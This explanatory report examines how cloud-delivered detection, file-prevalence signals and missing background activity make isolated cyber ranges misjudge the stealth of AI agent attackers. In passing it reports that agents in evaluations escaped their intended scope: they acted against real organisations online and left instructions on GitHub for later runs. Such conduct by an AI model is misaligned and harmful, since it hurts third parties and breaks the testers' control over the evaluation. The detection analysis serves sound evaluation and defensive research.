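# Whether isolated cyber ranges overstate or understate the stealth of AI attackers

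## Cyber ranges, detection and the two possible errors

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for testing or training in attack and defence. It contains servers, workstations, accounts, passwords and documents, as a company's network would, but no company depends on it, so an attacker can break into it without harming anyone. Ranges vary in size from a single machine to networks approaching the scale of a small internet. Most exist to train people, but the US research agency DARPA started the National Cyber Range so that the military could try out cyber tools under repeatable conditions.

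Testers have recently begun to put AI agents on ranges. An agent here is a language model with access to tools. It runs commands on a machine, reads the output and decides what to try next, for many hours if necessary. The tester gives it a starting point in or near the network and a goal, such as reaching a protected file, and records how far it gets.

Defenders also want to know whether anyone would have noticed the attack. A range can show this only if its defences behave like those of a production network, meaning an organisation's real network with real users and daily work. They may not, for two reasons that have opposite effects on how stealthy an attacker appears. Security products on a range without internet access lose the information their vendors normally supply from the cloud, so they may miss some of the attacker's activity. A range without users also has very little other activity,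 so whatever the products do catch is unusually easy to spot.

### Who tests AI agents on ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, often before their release, has published more about its ranges than most testers. It began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent attacks a vulnerable server and scores by finding a hidden string of text. These are easy to grade because a program only has to check the string. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained why the institute wanted an alternative to these challenges. Most of them run only on Linux, while corporate networks have many Windows machines. The challenge networks are also flat, meaning that every machine can see every other, and they contain few false trails. They rarely include defensive monitoring, and Ghanem described an agent's ability to avoid detection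 as "probably the first thing that I want to check".

AISI built its own ranges on physical servers that each run many virtual machines. The ranges have several operating systems, firewalls between parts of the network, and defensive tools placed where a real defender would place them, so testers can see whether the agent sets off the monitors. According to Ghanem, good ranges are hard to find because the people who could build one are busy defending the real systems it would imitate, and commercial training ranges tend to narrow the player's choices to teach one vulnerability at a time.

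The ranges have quickly become harder. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had solved a much better defended range in every completed run.

Irregular, a private firm that tests models for the leading AI developers before release, does similar work. It scores network attack and evasion of detection separately. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on network attack simulation and 52% on evasion, compared with 94% and 51% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Getting through a network and going unnoticed seem to be different skills, and the newer model improved mainly at the first. This makes it more important to know what a stealth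 score measures.

### Why testers isolate a range

The machines in an isolated range cannot reach the internet, and so cannot reach a security vendor's cloud service. The most obvious reason to build such a range is containment, since an agent that can execute any code might attack real systems. AISI therefore runs agents' commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits a model's access to outside systems (AISI, *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*). *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, also recommends controlled environments for higher-risk tests, including those where testers have switched off a model's built-in safeguards to see everything it can do. It warns against relying on prompts or safeguards to keep an agent in bounds.

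Testers also use isolated ranges to make tests repeatable. A tester who compares two models wants both to face the same network, but the internet changes daily. Agents can also change it for each other. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which one agent left instructions on the public code-hosting site GitHub. Later agents found and used them, so their runs were no longer fresh attempts.

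Internet access can also compromise the secrecy of the test. Ghanem noted that the solutions to public capture-the-flag challenges effectively leak because players like to publish write-ups. An agent with web access could look them up. Information can also leak from a private range, since many security products send unfamiliar files to their vendor for analysis when they are online.

Still, isolation has been less common in AI testing than these reasons would suggest. Until the summer of 2026, AISI gave agents open internet access by default in its cyber tests, on the grounds that a capable human attacker has it too. Irregular disclosed in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that a few of its evaluations had allowed internet access by mistake, and that some models had used it to take offensive action in the real world.

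AISI changed its practice after agents in the July test acted against real people and organisations online. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before resuming them. On 1 October 2026, in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it announced that it had made all three, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluation activity:

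- **Internet access.** AISI tightened its controls. Its stated plan was to build fine-grained network controls into the ranges and to require an active justification for internet access, which had been the default.
- **Monitoring.** AISI now watches evaluations in real time. The general security monitoring that caught the July activity was never designed to follow an evaluation as it ran. AISI wanted a system that could flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen.
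- **Test design.** AISI reassessed its evaluations and their environments, on the principle that a capable model may try to act beyond its remit. It also planned extra checks that each task is solvable by the intended route.

In August 2026 OpenAI also committed to reviewing how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access, and what isolation and monitoring it expects of them. But some security experts, quoted in Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), think that sealing models off could make their capabilities harder to understand.

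That debate is about the agent's access, but detection depends more on what the defended machines can reach. AISI gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. A tester can give the attacking machine that access while keeping the simulated company's servers offline, but the security software on those servers would then be as cut off as in a fully isolated range. Fine-grained controls could instead let the security software query its vendor while blocking all other traffic. But someone now has to argue for each such exception, so the October changes will most likely lead to more isolation.

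The new real-time monitoring is the laboratory's own safety measure, separate from the defences inside a range. If it detects an agent straying from the task, that is no evidence that the simulated company's defences would have detected the same agent.

### From record to alert to response

Suppose an agent has obtained an administrator's password, and at 03:12 it uses the password to start an unfamiliar program on a file server.

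The server runs endpoint detection and response software (EDR), which records activity on each machine, raises alerts and sometimes blocks what it finds. The EDR records when the program started, under which account, and what launched it. It usually adds a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Security staff call this raw record telemetry. Nearly all of it is uninteresting, because a working server starts harmless programs all day. An attacker is stealthy at this recording stage only if no record exists, for instance because nobody installed a sensor on that machine.

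Rules and statistical models stored on the machine or on the organisation's own servers then assess the event (local detection). The EDR may also send a live query about the file to the vendor's servers (cloud-delivered detection). If either method rates the event as suspicious enough, the tool raises an alert. Avoiding an alert is a weaker form of stealth than leaving no trace, because the log still records the program start and an investigator may well find it months later.

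The last stage is the response. Large organisations have a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches alerts, often around the clock. Its analysts can't investigate every alert, so they perform triage, looking into some and dismissing others. For example, an attacker might use an administrator's account to start an odd program on a file server, which sets off an alert. If the analyst on duty thinks the administrator was probably doing maintenance, the analyst closes the alert and the attack goes on. An attacker who sets off an alert can therefore still avoid a timely response, which is the kind of stealth that matters most to the victim.

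An EDR can block a program automatically, moments after raising an alert. People are slower but can be quick enough. When a monitoring alert exposed the July activity, AISI ended every run and isolated the relevant machines within an hour.

A grader who counts any alert as a detection measures only the alerting stage. An agent whose alert would have drawn an immediate response gets the same mark as one whose alert would have sat at the bottom of a long queue. The rule is understandably popular, because many ranges have no one to respond to alerts. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Zero Energy, the harder AISI range, had automated endpoint protection but no SOC and no human or AI incident response. The meaning of an evasion figure such as Irregular's 52% likewise depends on whether the agent had to avoid an alert, a block or a person.

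### The two suspected errors

Losing cloud signals mainly affects alerting. Vendors use data from many customers to estimate how far to trust a file, an address or a software signer. On an isolated range, the EDR still records telemetry, such as a program starting at 03:12, but it can't get the vendor data showing that the program is rare elsewhere. Without that data, it may have no reason to raise an alert. The agent then looks stealthier than it would in a company whose EDR is connected to the vendor's cloud.

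The lack of background activity on a cyber range distorts results mainly at the response stage. Background activity is the harmless events that users, administrators and software produce all day, some of which also set off alerts. On a range with no users, the agent may be the only one doing anything, so any alert almost certainly concerns the agent and triage is trivial. If the range has no analysts, a grader who counts every alert as a detection assumes that somebody would have picked it out and acted on it. Either way, the agent looks less stealthy than it would in a busy company.

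Each error can affect both alerting and response. Some products automatically block a file based on a cloud verdict, so losing the connection can prevent a response as well as an alert. Background activity affects alerting because administrators switch off rules that keep flagging harmless work. Some detectors also learn a baseline, a record of normal behaviour, and flag departures from it. If they learn it on an empty network, almost anything will look abnormal.

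A range overstates an attacker's stealth if it detects the attacker less often than a production network would, and understates it if it detects the attacker more often. Suppose the same agent carries out the same attack 20 times on an isolated range and 20 times on a production network.

| | Isolated range | Production network |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 20 | 20 |
| Attacks that left telemetry | 20 | 20 |
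| Attacks that raised an alert | 8 | 12 |
| Attacks that someone acted on in time | no analysts; the grader counts all 8 | 6 |

The range's grader reports 8 detections, while the company would have had 12 alerts, so the range overstates the agent's stealth if the measure is alerts. If the measure is whether anyone would have stopped the attack, the range understates stealth, because the company's analysts would have stopped only 6 attacks. This second result depends on how good the analysts are. If they acted in time on three quarters of their alerts, instead of the half assumed in the table, they would stop 9 attacks, and the range would overstate stealth on both measures.

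## Reputation, first-seen and prevalence signals, and product tests without them

In the invented example above, 20 attacks raised 12 alerts at the company and 8 on the isolated range. The size of the real gap depends on what a security product receives from its vendor during an attack and how much it can detect alone. Microsoft has documented its product, Defender, closely enough to follow this process step by step. Other vendors' products differ in the details.

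### What happens to an unknown program

Suppose an agent downloads a new program onto a Windows server, and the server runs Defender with a working connection.

Defender first checks the file locally. It compares the file with signatures, which are patterns that analysts have extracted from known malware, and runs small machine-learning models stored on the machine. Microsoft's *Windows Defender Antivirus cloud protection service* (2017) lists those models and local behaviour analysis among the company's methods for stopping new malware. So a product without a connection still has some means of catching a new tool.

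If the local check rates the file as suspicious but can't identify it, Defender queries Microsoft's servers. According to Microsoft's *Turn on block at first sight*, the servers look up the file's hash to see whether they have encountered the file before. If the result is inconclusive, Defender locks the file and uploads a copy for further analysis. Microsoft also mentions "detonation", running the file in a closed environment to watch what it does.

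The hold lasts 10 seconds by default, according to Microsoft's *Configure cloud block timeout period*, and administrators can extend it. When the hold ends, the program may run. A slower analysis comes too late to protect the first victim, but its verdict applies to all later encounters with the same file. Microsoft says the procedure can often cut the response time to new malware from hours to seconds.

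Because verdicts are shared, a vendor that analyses an agent's tool during the first run may block it at once in the second. Testers can therefore treat twenty runs against a connected product as independent only if the agent uses a different file in each run.

Microsoft calls this procedure "block at first sight". It works only if administrators have turned on cloud protection and automatic sample submission and keep Defender up to date, so an isolated range cannot use it. Even where it works, Defender applies it only to files that come from the internet. On an isolated range, testers have to put the agent's tools on a machine themselves, or the agent has to write them there. To estimate how much protection is missing from the range, testers would need to decide where each tool would have come from in the attack they are imitating.

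### The rule against rare programs

Defender has a separate rule that blocks a program from running unless it is already on enough machines, has existed for long enough, or is on a trusted list. Microsoft's *Attack surface reduction rules deployment* gives the prevalence threshold as 1,000 machines. A tool that an agent wrote ten minutes ago will normally meet none of the three criteria. Of Defender's documented features, this rule targets such a tool most directly.

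According to Microsoft's *Attack surface reduction rules reference*, the rule requires cloud protection, which Defender uses to keep the trusted list current. The reference doesn't cover what happens if administrators leave the rule on and the connection is lost. Defender might block everything missing from its last copy of the list, or it might block nothing, so a range builder would have to test it.

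Losing this rule would not change a stealth score based on EDR alerts, because the reference shows that the rule raises none. When the rule blocks a program, the user may see a pop-up, and security staff can search for the event afterwards. On an unattended file server, nobody would see the pop-up. The agent's score might still change a lot if the grader counts blocked programs instead.

Many companies may not have the rule on. Microsoft's *Is attack surface reduction part of Windows?* lists it as not configured by default, and even demanding security guides have become cautious about it. An earlier version of the US Defense Department's configuration guide told administrators to block programs that fail the test (*Microsoft Defender AV must block executable files from running*, an automated check by the security firm Tenable based on that guide). The February 2026 version asks them only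 to audit, which means logging what the rule would have blocked (STIG Viewer, *Microsoft Defender AV must audit executable files from running*, 2026). The benchmark of the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit body, also recommends auditing and warns that organisations may find blocking too strict, according to Tenable's check for it.

If testers assume that a real company would have blocked every rare program, they will overestimate how much protection the isolated range leaves out. At a company that follows the current guides exactly, the agent's tool would run and leave a log entry that somebody might read later.

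Other rules in the same family depend on the cloud to different degrees. Here are six of the 19:

| What the rule acts on | Lists cloud protection as a requirement | Raises an EDR alert |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that are rare, new and not on the trusted list | Yes | No |
| Scripts that someone seems to have deliberately obscured | Yes | Yes |
| Programs that resemble ransomware | Yes | Yes |
| Theft of passwords from Windows' memory | No | No |
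| Programs started through two common remote administration tools | No | No |
| Unsigned programs run from a USB drive | No | Yes |

The rule on obscured scripts may matter more for AI agents than the one on rare programs, because agents often write scripts and this rule does raise alerts. The ransomware rule also uses the cloud to exempt files that Microsoft's servers have classified as harmless or that are common enough.

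Only three of the 19 rules list cloud protection as a requirement, but losing it probably affects alerts more than that number suggests. Microsoft states that these rules raise EDR alerts on machines where administrators have set cloud blocking to one of its strictest levels. Microsoft's *Attack surface reduction* calls cloud protection critical to the rules in general and tells administrators to allow connections to the service. An isolated range could therefore block an action with a local rule but not produce the alert that a connected company would receive.

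### Why a newly written tool depends on these signals

Signatures work because attackers reuse malware. Analysts examine a malicious file, extract a pattern, and send it to every customer. Where possible, they write a generic signature that covers a family of related files, as *A Large-Scale Study of File Prevalence* (Jonas, Herley and colleagues, 2011) describes. If an AI agent writes a program for a single job, no analyst will have examined it, and it may not belong to any family. Some of these programs will still resemble older tools because models learn from published code, so a generic signature might match them.

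Reputation doesn't help much either, because it needs a history. Polonium, a system from 2011, rated a file by the hygiene of the machines it appeared on, so a file found mostly on badly infected machines was considered probably malicious. Li, Roundy and colleagues, in *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files*, point out that such methods can't protect customers from the earliest copies of a file, because they need several copies before they can judge it. Most malicious files appear only once.

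The vendor does know that nobody has seen the file before. This is the first-seen signal, and the number of machines that have the file is the prevalence signal. An offline product can't reconstruct either. It can tell that a file matches no signature, but the same is true of every harmless program on the server. Only the vendor's count distinguishes a program that ten million people use from one that exists on a single machine.

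Vendors valued prevalence long before AI wrote malware. F-Secure's *What's the deal with prevalence* recounts that criminals had automated making slightly different copies of their malware, so every new sample was unique. This defeated simple signatures but left each file rare. Li and colleagues found that 75% of known malware files appeared on only one machine in 2012, and 86% in 2015. An agent that writes a new tool for each attack also produces rare files, as a side effect.

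Local detection could plausibly fill the gap. Li and colleagues trained a classifier using only a file's properties, such as its size, its structure and the Windows functions it calls. After they filtered out the obviously harmless files, the classifier caught 92% of the remaining malicious files that appeared on only one machine and wrongly flagged 1.4% of harmless ones. A vendor can store such a model on the customer's machine, where it needs no connection.

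But the malicious files in that study came largely from a limited number of malware families, and many carried traces of the tools that criminals use to disguise code. A plain program that an agent wrote in a few minutes may have no such traces and may look like an administrator's work, so it is unknown how well this kind of classifier would do on agents' tools. The offline product is more likely to catch an unfamiliar tool by its behaviour, because local rules can react if the tool tries, say, to steal passwords. The cloud therefore matters most for catching the tool before it acts.

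### The same malware, offline and online

Consumer antivirus tests come closest to measuring the loss directly. For its *Malware Protection Test* (2026), the testing laboratory AV-Comparatives collected 10,000 malicious files and tried them on 20 products in March 2026. Every product ran on an up-to-date Windows 11 machine with default settings.

Each product first scanned the files offline and then online. To test behavioural detection, the testers then ran every file that the scans had missed, always with an online connection. They counted a miss if the product failed to prevent or reverse all of the malware's changes. They also scanned and ran a set of harmless files to count false alarms. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2025), the previous September's edition, used the same sequence.

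| Product | Detected by offline scan | Detected by online scan | Stopped in the end, online | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 97.6% | 97.6% | 99.94% | 4 |
| ESET | 96.4% | 96.7% | 99.93% | 16 |
| Kaspersky | 92.1% | 97.8% | 99.97% | 2 |
| Microsoft | 89.2% | 98.1% | 99.93% | 3 |
| McAfee | 86.1% | 99.2% | 99.97% | 14 |
| Trend Micro | 85.6% | 93.4% | 99.09% | 8 |
| Quick Heal | 70.4% | 88.3% | 99.50% | 16 |
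| Panda | 56.1% | 88.2% | 99.17% | 54 |
| Average of all 20 | 91.2% | 96.8% | 99.79% | 14 |

The average product missed about 880 of the 10,000 files offline and 320 online, a difference of 5.6 percentage points. Microsoft's product missed 1,080 offline and 190 online, and McAfee's missed 1,390 and 80. ESET's missed only 30 more files offline than online, and Bitdefender's scored the same both ways. Disconnecting a range therefore weakens McAfee's product far more than ESET's, and a stealth result from an isolated range means little unless the tester names the product.

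The average also makes the offline results look somewhat better than they are, because several brands share a detection engine. Three other products use Bitdefender's engine, three use Avira's, and AVG and Norton use Avast's. All of these products do well offline. If each engine is counted once, the average gap grows from 5.6 points to about 8.

Neither figure measures the gap in protection. AV-Comparatives never ran the leftover files offline, so nobody knows how many of them local behavioural detection would have stopped. If it had stopped none, the average product would have stopped 91.2% of files offline and 99.79% online, a gap of 8.6 points. If it had stopped nearly all of them, the gap would have almost vanished. For Microsoft's product, the upper limit is 10.7 points. An isolated range with behavioural detection falls somewhere between these limits, at least for malware like this.

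AV-Comparatives also noticed that a few products may detect some threats in an offline scan and then miss them online, possibly because the local engine scans more aggressively without the cloud. False alarms can rise too, since the product can no longer check the vendor's cloud for whether a file is known to be harmless. These effects didn't outweigh the cloud's overall advantage for any of the 20 products. But an aggressive local engine might flag an agent's unfamiliar program that a cloud lookup might clear, so isolation could make the agent look less stealthy for some tools and products.

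#### What the scores cannot show about new tools

These numbers are hard to apply to AI agents mainly because of how the files were chosen. AV-Comparatives consulted telemetry to pick recent, prevalent malware, because its readers want to know whether a product will protect them from common threats. It stopped collecting files at the beginning of February and tested at the beginning of March, which gave vendors about a month to analyse them. An agent's new tool has no prevalence, and security vendors have had no time to analyse it.

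Offline detection of a new tool would probably fall well below 91%, since no signature exists for it. Online detection would probably fall too, because part of the cloud's advantage in the test comes from signatures that vendors keep on their servers, and those don't exist for the new tool either. The online product would still have the rarity signals and could analyse the file on a server. The test doesn't show whether these would add 2 points or 50 to the detection rate for an agent's tool, so 5.6 points is not a reliable estimate of the error in a cyber range.

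The products are consumer ones, too, whereas most companies use EDR, which also draws on a series of events across machines. AV-Comparatives runs a separate test for enterprise products, and PR Newswire's *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) reports that 11 of 14 passed in September. A pass shows that the product as a whole worked, but not how much the machine detected and how much the cloud contributed.

One other test does use unfamiliar-looking programs without any connection. In January 2026, AV-Comparatives tested products meant for factories, power plants and similar sites, whose machines often have no internet access by design (*Operational Technology Protection Certification 2026*, 2026). The testers assumed that an attacker already had access to a Windows 10 machine and tried five ways of passing off an untrusted program as legitimate. To earn a certificate, a product had to prevent all five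 from running and still let a genuine software update through. Two products earned one.

Offline products can therefore stop untrusted programs, at least if they are built to control what may run. This weakens any blanket claim that isolation prevents defences from detecting attacks. But the laboratory publishes reports only on products that pass, so we can't tell from the two successes how an ordinary product would do. Products that depend on the cloud to decide what to trust weren't eligible. A range that imitates a power plant should probably use offline products and would lose little realism by doing so, but a range that imitates an office should not, because a real office would have an internet connection.

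### Rarity as evidence of malice

Vendors have long known that most rare files are harmless, but the analysis so far depends on the assumption that a connected vendor would treat a rare file as suspicious.

Jonas and colleagues used data from a Microsoft tool that checked whether a computer could run Windows 7. Between June 2010 and July 2011, 20.7 million machines reported 36.9 million different files. Half of the files appeared on only one machine, but the researchers argued that at least 99.5% of all the files were not malware. They concluded that rarity alone could not justify blocking a program.

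Microsoft and Symantec produced the largest shares of the single-machine files, just as they did of files overall, so obscure software makers were not the main cause. Many popular programs are delivered in a slightly different form to each computer. The researchers also compared two versions of Google's Chrome browser released ten days apart. Of the 64 files in each version's folder, all but one had a new hash, although the names and sizes matched.

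The study by Li and colleagues covered a later period and more machines, using data from 100 million computers whose owners had agreed to share it with Symantec's Norton products. In 2015, 89% of program files existed on only one machine, up from 81% in 2012. At any given moment the share was 94%, because some files first seen on one machine later turn up on others. Among these single-machine files, harmless ones outnumbered malicious ones by 80 to 1.

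The largest source of harmless unique files was .NET, a Microsoft framework that compiles programs on the machine where they will run and fits them to its hardware, so the compiled file usually differs from one machine to the next. Other programs are unique because the file contains a serial number or licence key, and an interrupted download also has its own hash.

The 80-to-1 ratio describes all program files on people's machines, but most security decisions concern a narrower group, so the ratio doesn't settle whether losing the rarity signal matters much. *Exploring the Long Tail of (Malicious) Software Downloads*, by Rahbarinia, Balduzzi and Perdisci, covers programs that users had downloaded from the web and then run. The data came from 1.1 million machines belonging to customers of the security firm Trend Micro, over seven months in 2014. Almost 90% of the 1.8 million files appeared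 on a single machine, much as in the other studies. Yet the researchers could label 9.9% as malicious and only 2.3% as harmless, so known malware outnumbered known harmless files by more than four to one.

Some of the difference comes from how Trend Micro collected the data. It left out downloads from trusted addresses, such as Microsoft's updates, and it stopped reporting a file once 20 machines had downloaded it. Much of the malware was adware or other unwanted software, which has little in common with an intruder's tools. Two years later, 83% of the files were still unidentified. The true ratio could be quite different from four to one.

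Still, the two studies are consistent. A file's rarity is weak evidence that it is malicious, since Windows creates millions of rare files, but the evidence is much stronger if somebody has just downloaded the file from an unfamiliar address. This may be one reason Microsoft restricts block at first sight to files from the internet. Losing the count of machines therefore matters less in a range than losing the vendor's ability to combine that count with other facts about the file, some of which also come from the cloud.

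A digital signature, with which a software maker vouches for a file, doesn't reliably show that a rare program is safe. In the Trend Micro data, 66% of malicious files had one, compared with about 31% of harmless files, apparently because criminals made more effort to look legitimate.

How suspicious a new file is also depends on the machine it is on. In the 2011 data, 77.5% of machines had no files that were unique to them, while one machine had 1,528. Among the fifth of machines with the fewest programs, 88.7% had none. Li and colleagues also found that certain virtual desktop software was a strong sign that a machine had no unique files, probably because administrators tightly controlled such machines, whereas developers' tools were a sign that it had some. A new program is thus far more suspicious on a locked-down file server than on a developer's laptop, so losing the cloud signal should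 overstate an agent's stealth more when it attacks servers.

Products with working cloud connections can also fail to identify files. In the Trend Micro data, 69% of machines had run at least one program that neither Trend Micro nor dozens of other antivirus engines could firmly classify even two years later. A new tool may well be classed as "unknown" in production, and the outcome then depends on how strictly the company treats unknown files.

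The newest of the three datasets ends in 2015, and no later public count on the same scale seems to have replaced it. Vendors have newer counts but mostly don't publish them. The share of files found on only one machine was rising at the time, and it has quite possibly risen further, as people who could not program before now have AI write small programs for them. If so, rarity has become a weaker signal since these studies, and a range loses somewhat less by being isolated than the studies suggest.

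### What reconnecting a range restores

Letting the range's security software reach its vendor only partly corrects the error. It restores the queries, the uploads and the current trusted list, but not the contrast between the attacker's program and everything else on the network.

In an office, the browser and the accounting package also run on thousands of other companies' machines, while the intruder's program runs nowhere else. On a range, the builders have often written much of the software themselves, including the web application with the planted flaw, the scripts that create accounts, and perhaps a program that imitates employees at work. The security vendor has never seen any of this software, so when Defender looks up the agent's tool and the simulated company's payroll program, it reports both as new and rare.

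Real companies have this problem too. A guide for administrators, *Block Executable Files with Prevalence Age or Trusted List Criteria*, warns that Microsoft's prevalence rule may block a company's own applications by mistake, and recommends adding them to a list of exceptions. But after a few years, a company's payroll program meets any sensible age criterion, even if no other company uses it. Testers who rebuild the range before each run can't give the range's software that history, and .NET may compile a new set of unique files on every fresh machine.

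If the range builder sets the prevalence rule to block, parts of the simulated company may stop working. If the builder adds exceptions for the custom software, the rule covers less than it would in an office. If the builder sets the rule to audit, the log fills with entries about the range's own programs, and the agent's tool is one more entry among them. The range would then have more noise of this kind than a busy office, even though it has no users.

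A connected range can also make the agent seem less stealthy than it is. If a vendor judges files by the machines they appear on, as Polonium did, a machine that has hosted attack tools every week for a year will have a bad reputation. The vendor may then distrust any new file on it, including one that would have passed on an ordinary office computer. Rebuilding the machine under a new identity would erase that reputation, but it would also make all the machine's software new again.

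## Background activity, false alarms and traffic experiments

A range reconnected to the vendor still has no users. Without them, it understates an agent's stealth, and the size of the error depends largely on how many false alerts their work would have set off.

### Why most alerts are false

A detector can classify nearly every event correctly and still raise mostly false alarms, because almost all activity on a production network is harmless. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson calculated the size of this effect for a hypothetical office with a few servers and a couple of dozen users. The office produces a million log records a day, and Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Counting every ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day, two of which are part of an attack.

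Let I stand for an attack event and A for an alert. The chance that a random event belongs to an attack, P(I), is 2 in 100,000, or 0.00002. Testers usually measure the detection rate, P(A|I) (the chance that an attack event raises an alert), and the false-alarm rate, P(A|not I) (the chance that a harmless event raises one). But an analyst who receives an alert needs to know P(I|A), the chance that the alert concerns a real attack.

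Of all events, a share P(I) × P(A|I) are attacks that raise an alert, and a share P(not I) × P(A|not I) are harmless events that raise one anyway. Dividing the real alerts by all alerts gives Bayes' rule:

P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) / [P(I) × P(A|I) + P(not I) × P(A|not I)]

The formula multiplies the detection rate by 0.00002 and the false-alarm rate by 0.99998, so the false-alarm rate decides almost everything.

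| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 1.4 | 1 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 100 | 2% |
| 90% | 1 in 100 | 1.8 | 1,000 | 0.2% |

The top three rows are Axelsson's cases. The bottom row describes a detector that catches 90% of attack events and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On 100,000 harmless events it raises 1,000 false alerts, and only about one alert in 560 is real.

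On a range with no harmless events, the same detector still catches 90% of attack events, and every alert is real. A grader who counts alerts would give the agent the same stealth score on both networks, although the analysts' task is very different.

Suppose the analysts can investigate 50 alerts a day and choose them at random. In the company, they would open about 5% of the real alerts and so investigate 4.5% of attack events, compared with 90% on the range. This twentyfold gap is close to a worst case, because in practice analysts sort alerts by severity, and an agent that works for hours gives them several chances to notice it.

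Security products also combine alerts, but this helps less than it would if false alerts fell at random. If the 1,000 false alerts were spread randomly across 1,000 machines and 24 hours, three or more would land on the same machine in the same clock hour only about once every four days, and a product that reported only such clusters would be nearly free of false alarms. According to *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of language models that sort alerts, false positives in production come from legitimate work that resembles an attack. An administrator repairing a server may easily set off three in ten minutes.

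The share of a detector's alarms that are correct depends partly on how common attacks are. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025) gives an example with one attack event for every 100 harmless ones. A detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate then raises 100 false alarms for every 99 correct ones. On a range with only a few scheduled tasks, an agent that runs thousands of commands may produce most of the activity itself, so almost any detector would look precise there.

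### The simulated air base

Researchers had a similar problem long before AI agents, when they built artificial networks to test intrusion detectors. In 1998 and 1999, DARPA paid MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to simulate the traffic of an Air Force base, because recordings from a real one would have exposed private messages. The 1999 evaluation used more than 200 attacks of 58 types, and eight organisations took part (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000, *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*). The scoring allowed each system ten false alarms a day, and the best four caught between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect.

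AI testers could sensibly adopt a limit on false alarms, but it only works if the background activity sets off false alarms as real activity would. McHugh, in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, found no sign in the public record that anyone had checked whether the laboratory's background activity did so. The laboratory had matched the word statistics of emails and the frequency of various Unix commands, but a tester can't use either to predict how often a detector will mistake the traffic for an attack.

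McHugh also pointed out that real internet traffic is full of malformed packets, fragments that don't match their own labels, and sudden floods from badly written software. Some of this traffic looks just like an attack. As far as McHugh could tell, the laboratory had not considered including such packets in the background.

The simulated base also carried very little traffic. On the four days McHugh sampled, it averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, supposedly for hundreds of workstations, while one university building with about 100 workstations averaged around 500. If false alarms grow in proportion to traffic, as McHugh expected, ten a day at the simulated base would correspond to at least 100 a day in the university building.

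Other weaknesses made the attacks easier to find. The network was flat, a flaw Ghanem also finds in capture-the-flag challenges. Most attacks hit a few machines, so a developer could have improved a system's score by ignoring all the others. Axelsson noticed that the systems' detection rates fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks but their false alarms did not rise, and suspected that this was because the laboratory had varied the attacks between training and test but not the background activity.

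It was still unclear whether all this had changed the scores. McHugh's answer was "Perhaps and perhaps not", and he put the burden of proof on the people who had built the simulation.

### What happened when researchers added real traffic

Mahoney and Chan (2003) answered much of the question by experiment in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*. They first built a detector too crude to work on a real network. It reads one byte in each packet that opens a connection to the base. During a week without attacks, it records which of the 256 possible values occur. After that, it raises an alarm whenever any other value appears.

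The version that read the third byte of the sender's address detected 79 of 177 attacks, or 45%, with 43 false alarms over the two test weeks. That result would have put it among the best systems in the original evaluation. When Mahoney and Chan added real traffic, it detected none.

The real traffic came from the main server of a university computer science department, recorded on weekdays over ten weeks in 2002. It was far more varied than the simulation:

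| Property of incoming traffic | Different values in the simulation | Different values in real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Outside addresses opening connections | 29 | 24,924 |
| Time-to-live counter in the packet | 9 | 177 |
| TCP window size, a connection setting | 7 | 523 |
| Names of browsers and other web clients | 5 | 807 |
| Versions of the SSH remote-login program | 1 | 32 |

The real sample was a few times larger and three years newer, but that can't plausibly account for these differences. Only 29 outside addresses contacted the base in attack-free weeks, so an attacker using a new address stood out at once. At the university, unfamiliar addresses made contact all day, so another one would not have stood out.

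Some of the clues had nothing to do with the attacks themselves. Every packet has a time-to-live counter, which each router lowers by one as it passes the packet on. In the simulation, the counter was one lower in many hostile packets than in the harmless ones. Mahoney and Chan think this was because the laboratory had generated attacks and background traffic on different physical machines, so detectors that used the counter were recognising the attackers' computer rather than an attack.

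#### The mixing experiment

To test proper detectors, the researchers combined one hour of real traffic with each hour of simulated traffic. They changed the timestamps so that the university server seemed to be part of the base, and left the simulated attacks unchanged.

They also left the simulated background in, which does little harm. If the simulation contains r<sub>S</sub> different values of some property and the real traffic contains r<sub>R</sub>, the mixture contains at least the larger of the two numbers and at most their sum. For example, the mixture has between 24,924 and 24,953 different outside addresses. A detector trained on it is therefore exposed to practically the same variety as one trained on real traffic alone.

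Mahoney and Chan ran five anomaly detectors, four of them their own, on the simulated data and on the mixture. These detectors flag traffic that departs from their training data. Each was allowed 100 false alarms in total, except SPADE, which was allowed 200 because it detected so little. Mahoney and Chan also judged whether each detection made sense. For example, an unfamiliar address is a plausible sign of an attack on a password-protected service, but not of one on a public web server, where unfamiliar visitors are normal.

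| Detector | Detections, simulated traffic | Of these, plausible | Detections, mixed traffic | Of these, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPADE | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| PHAD | 51 | 31 | 23 | 19 |
| ALAD | 47 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| LERAD | 87 | 49 | 30 | 25 |
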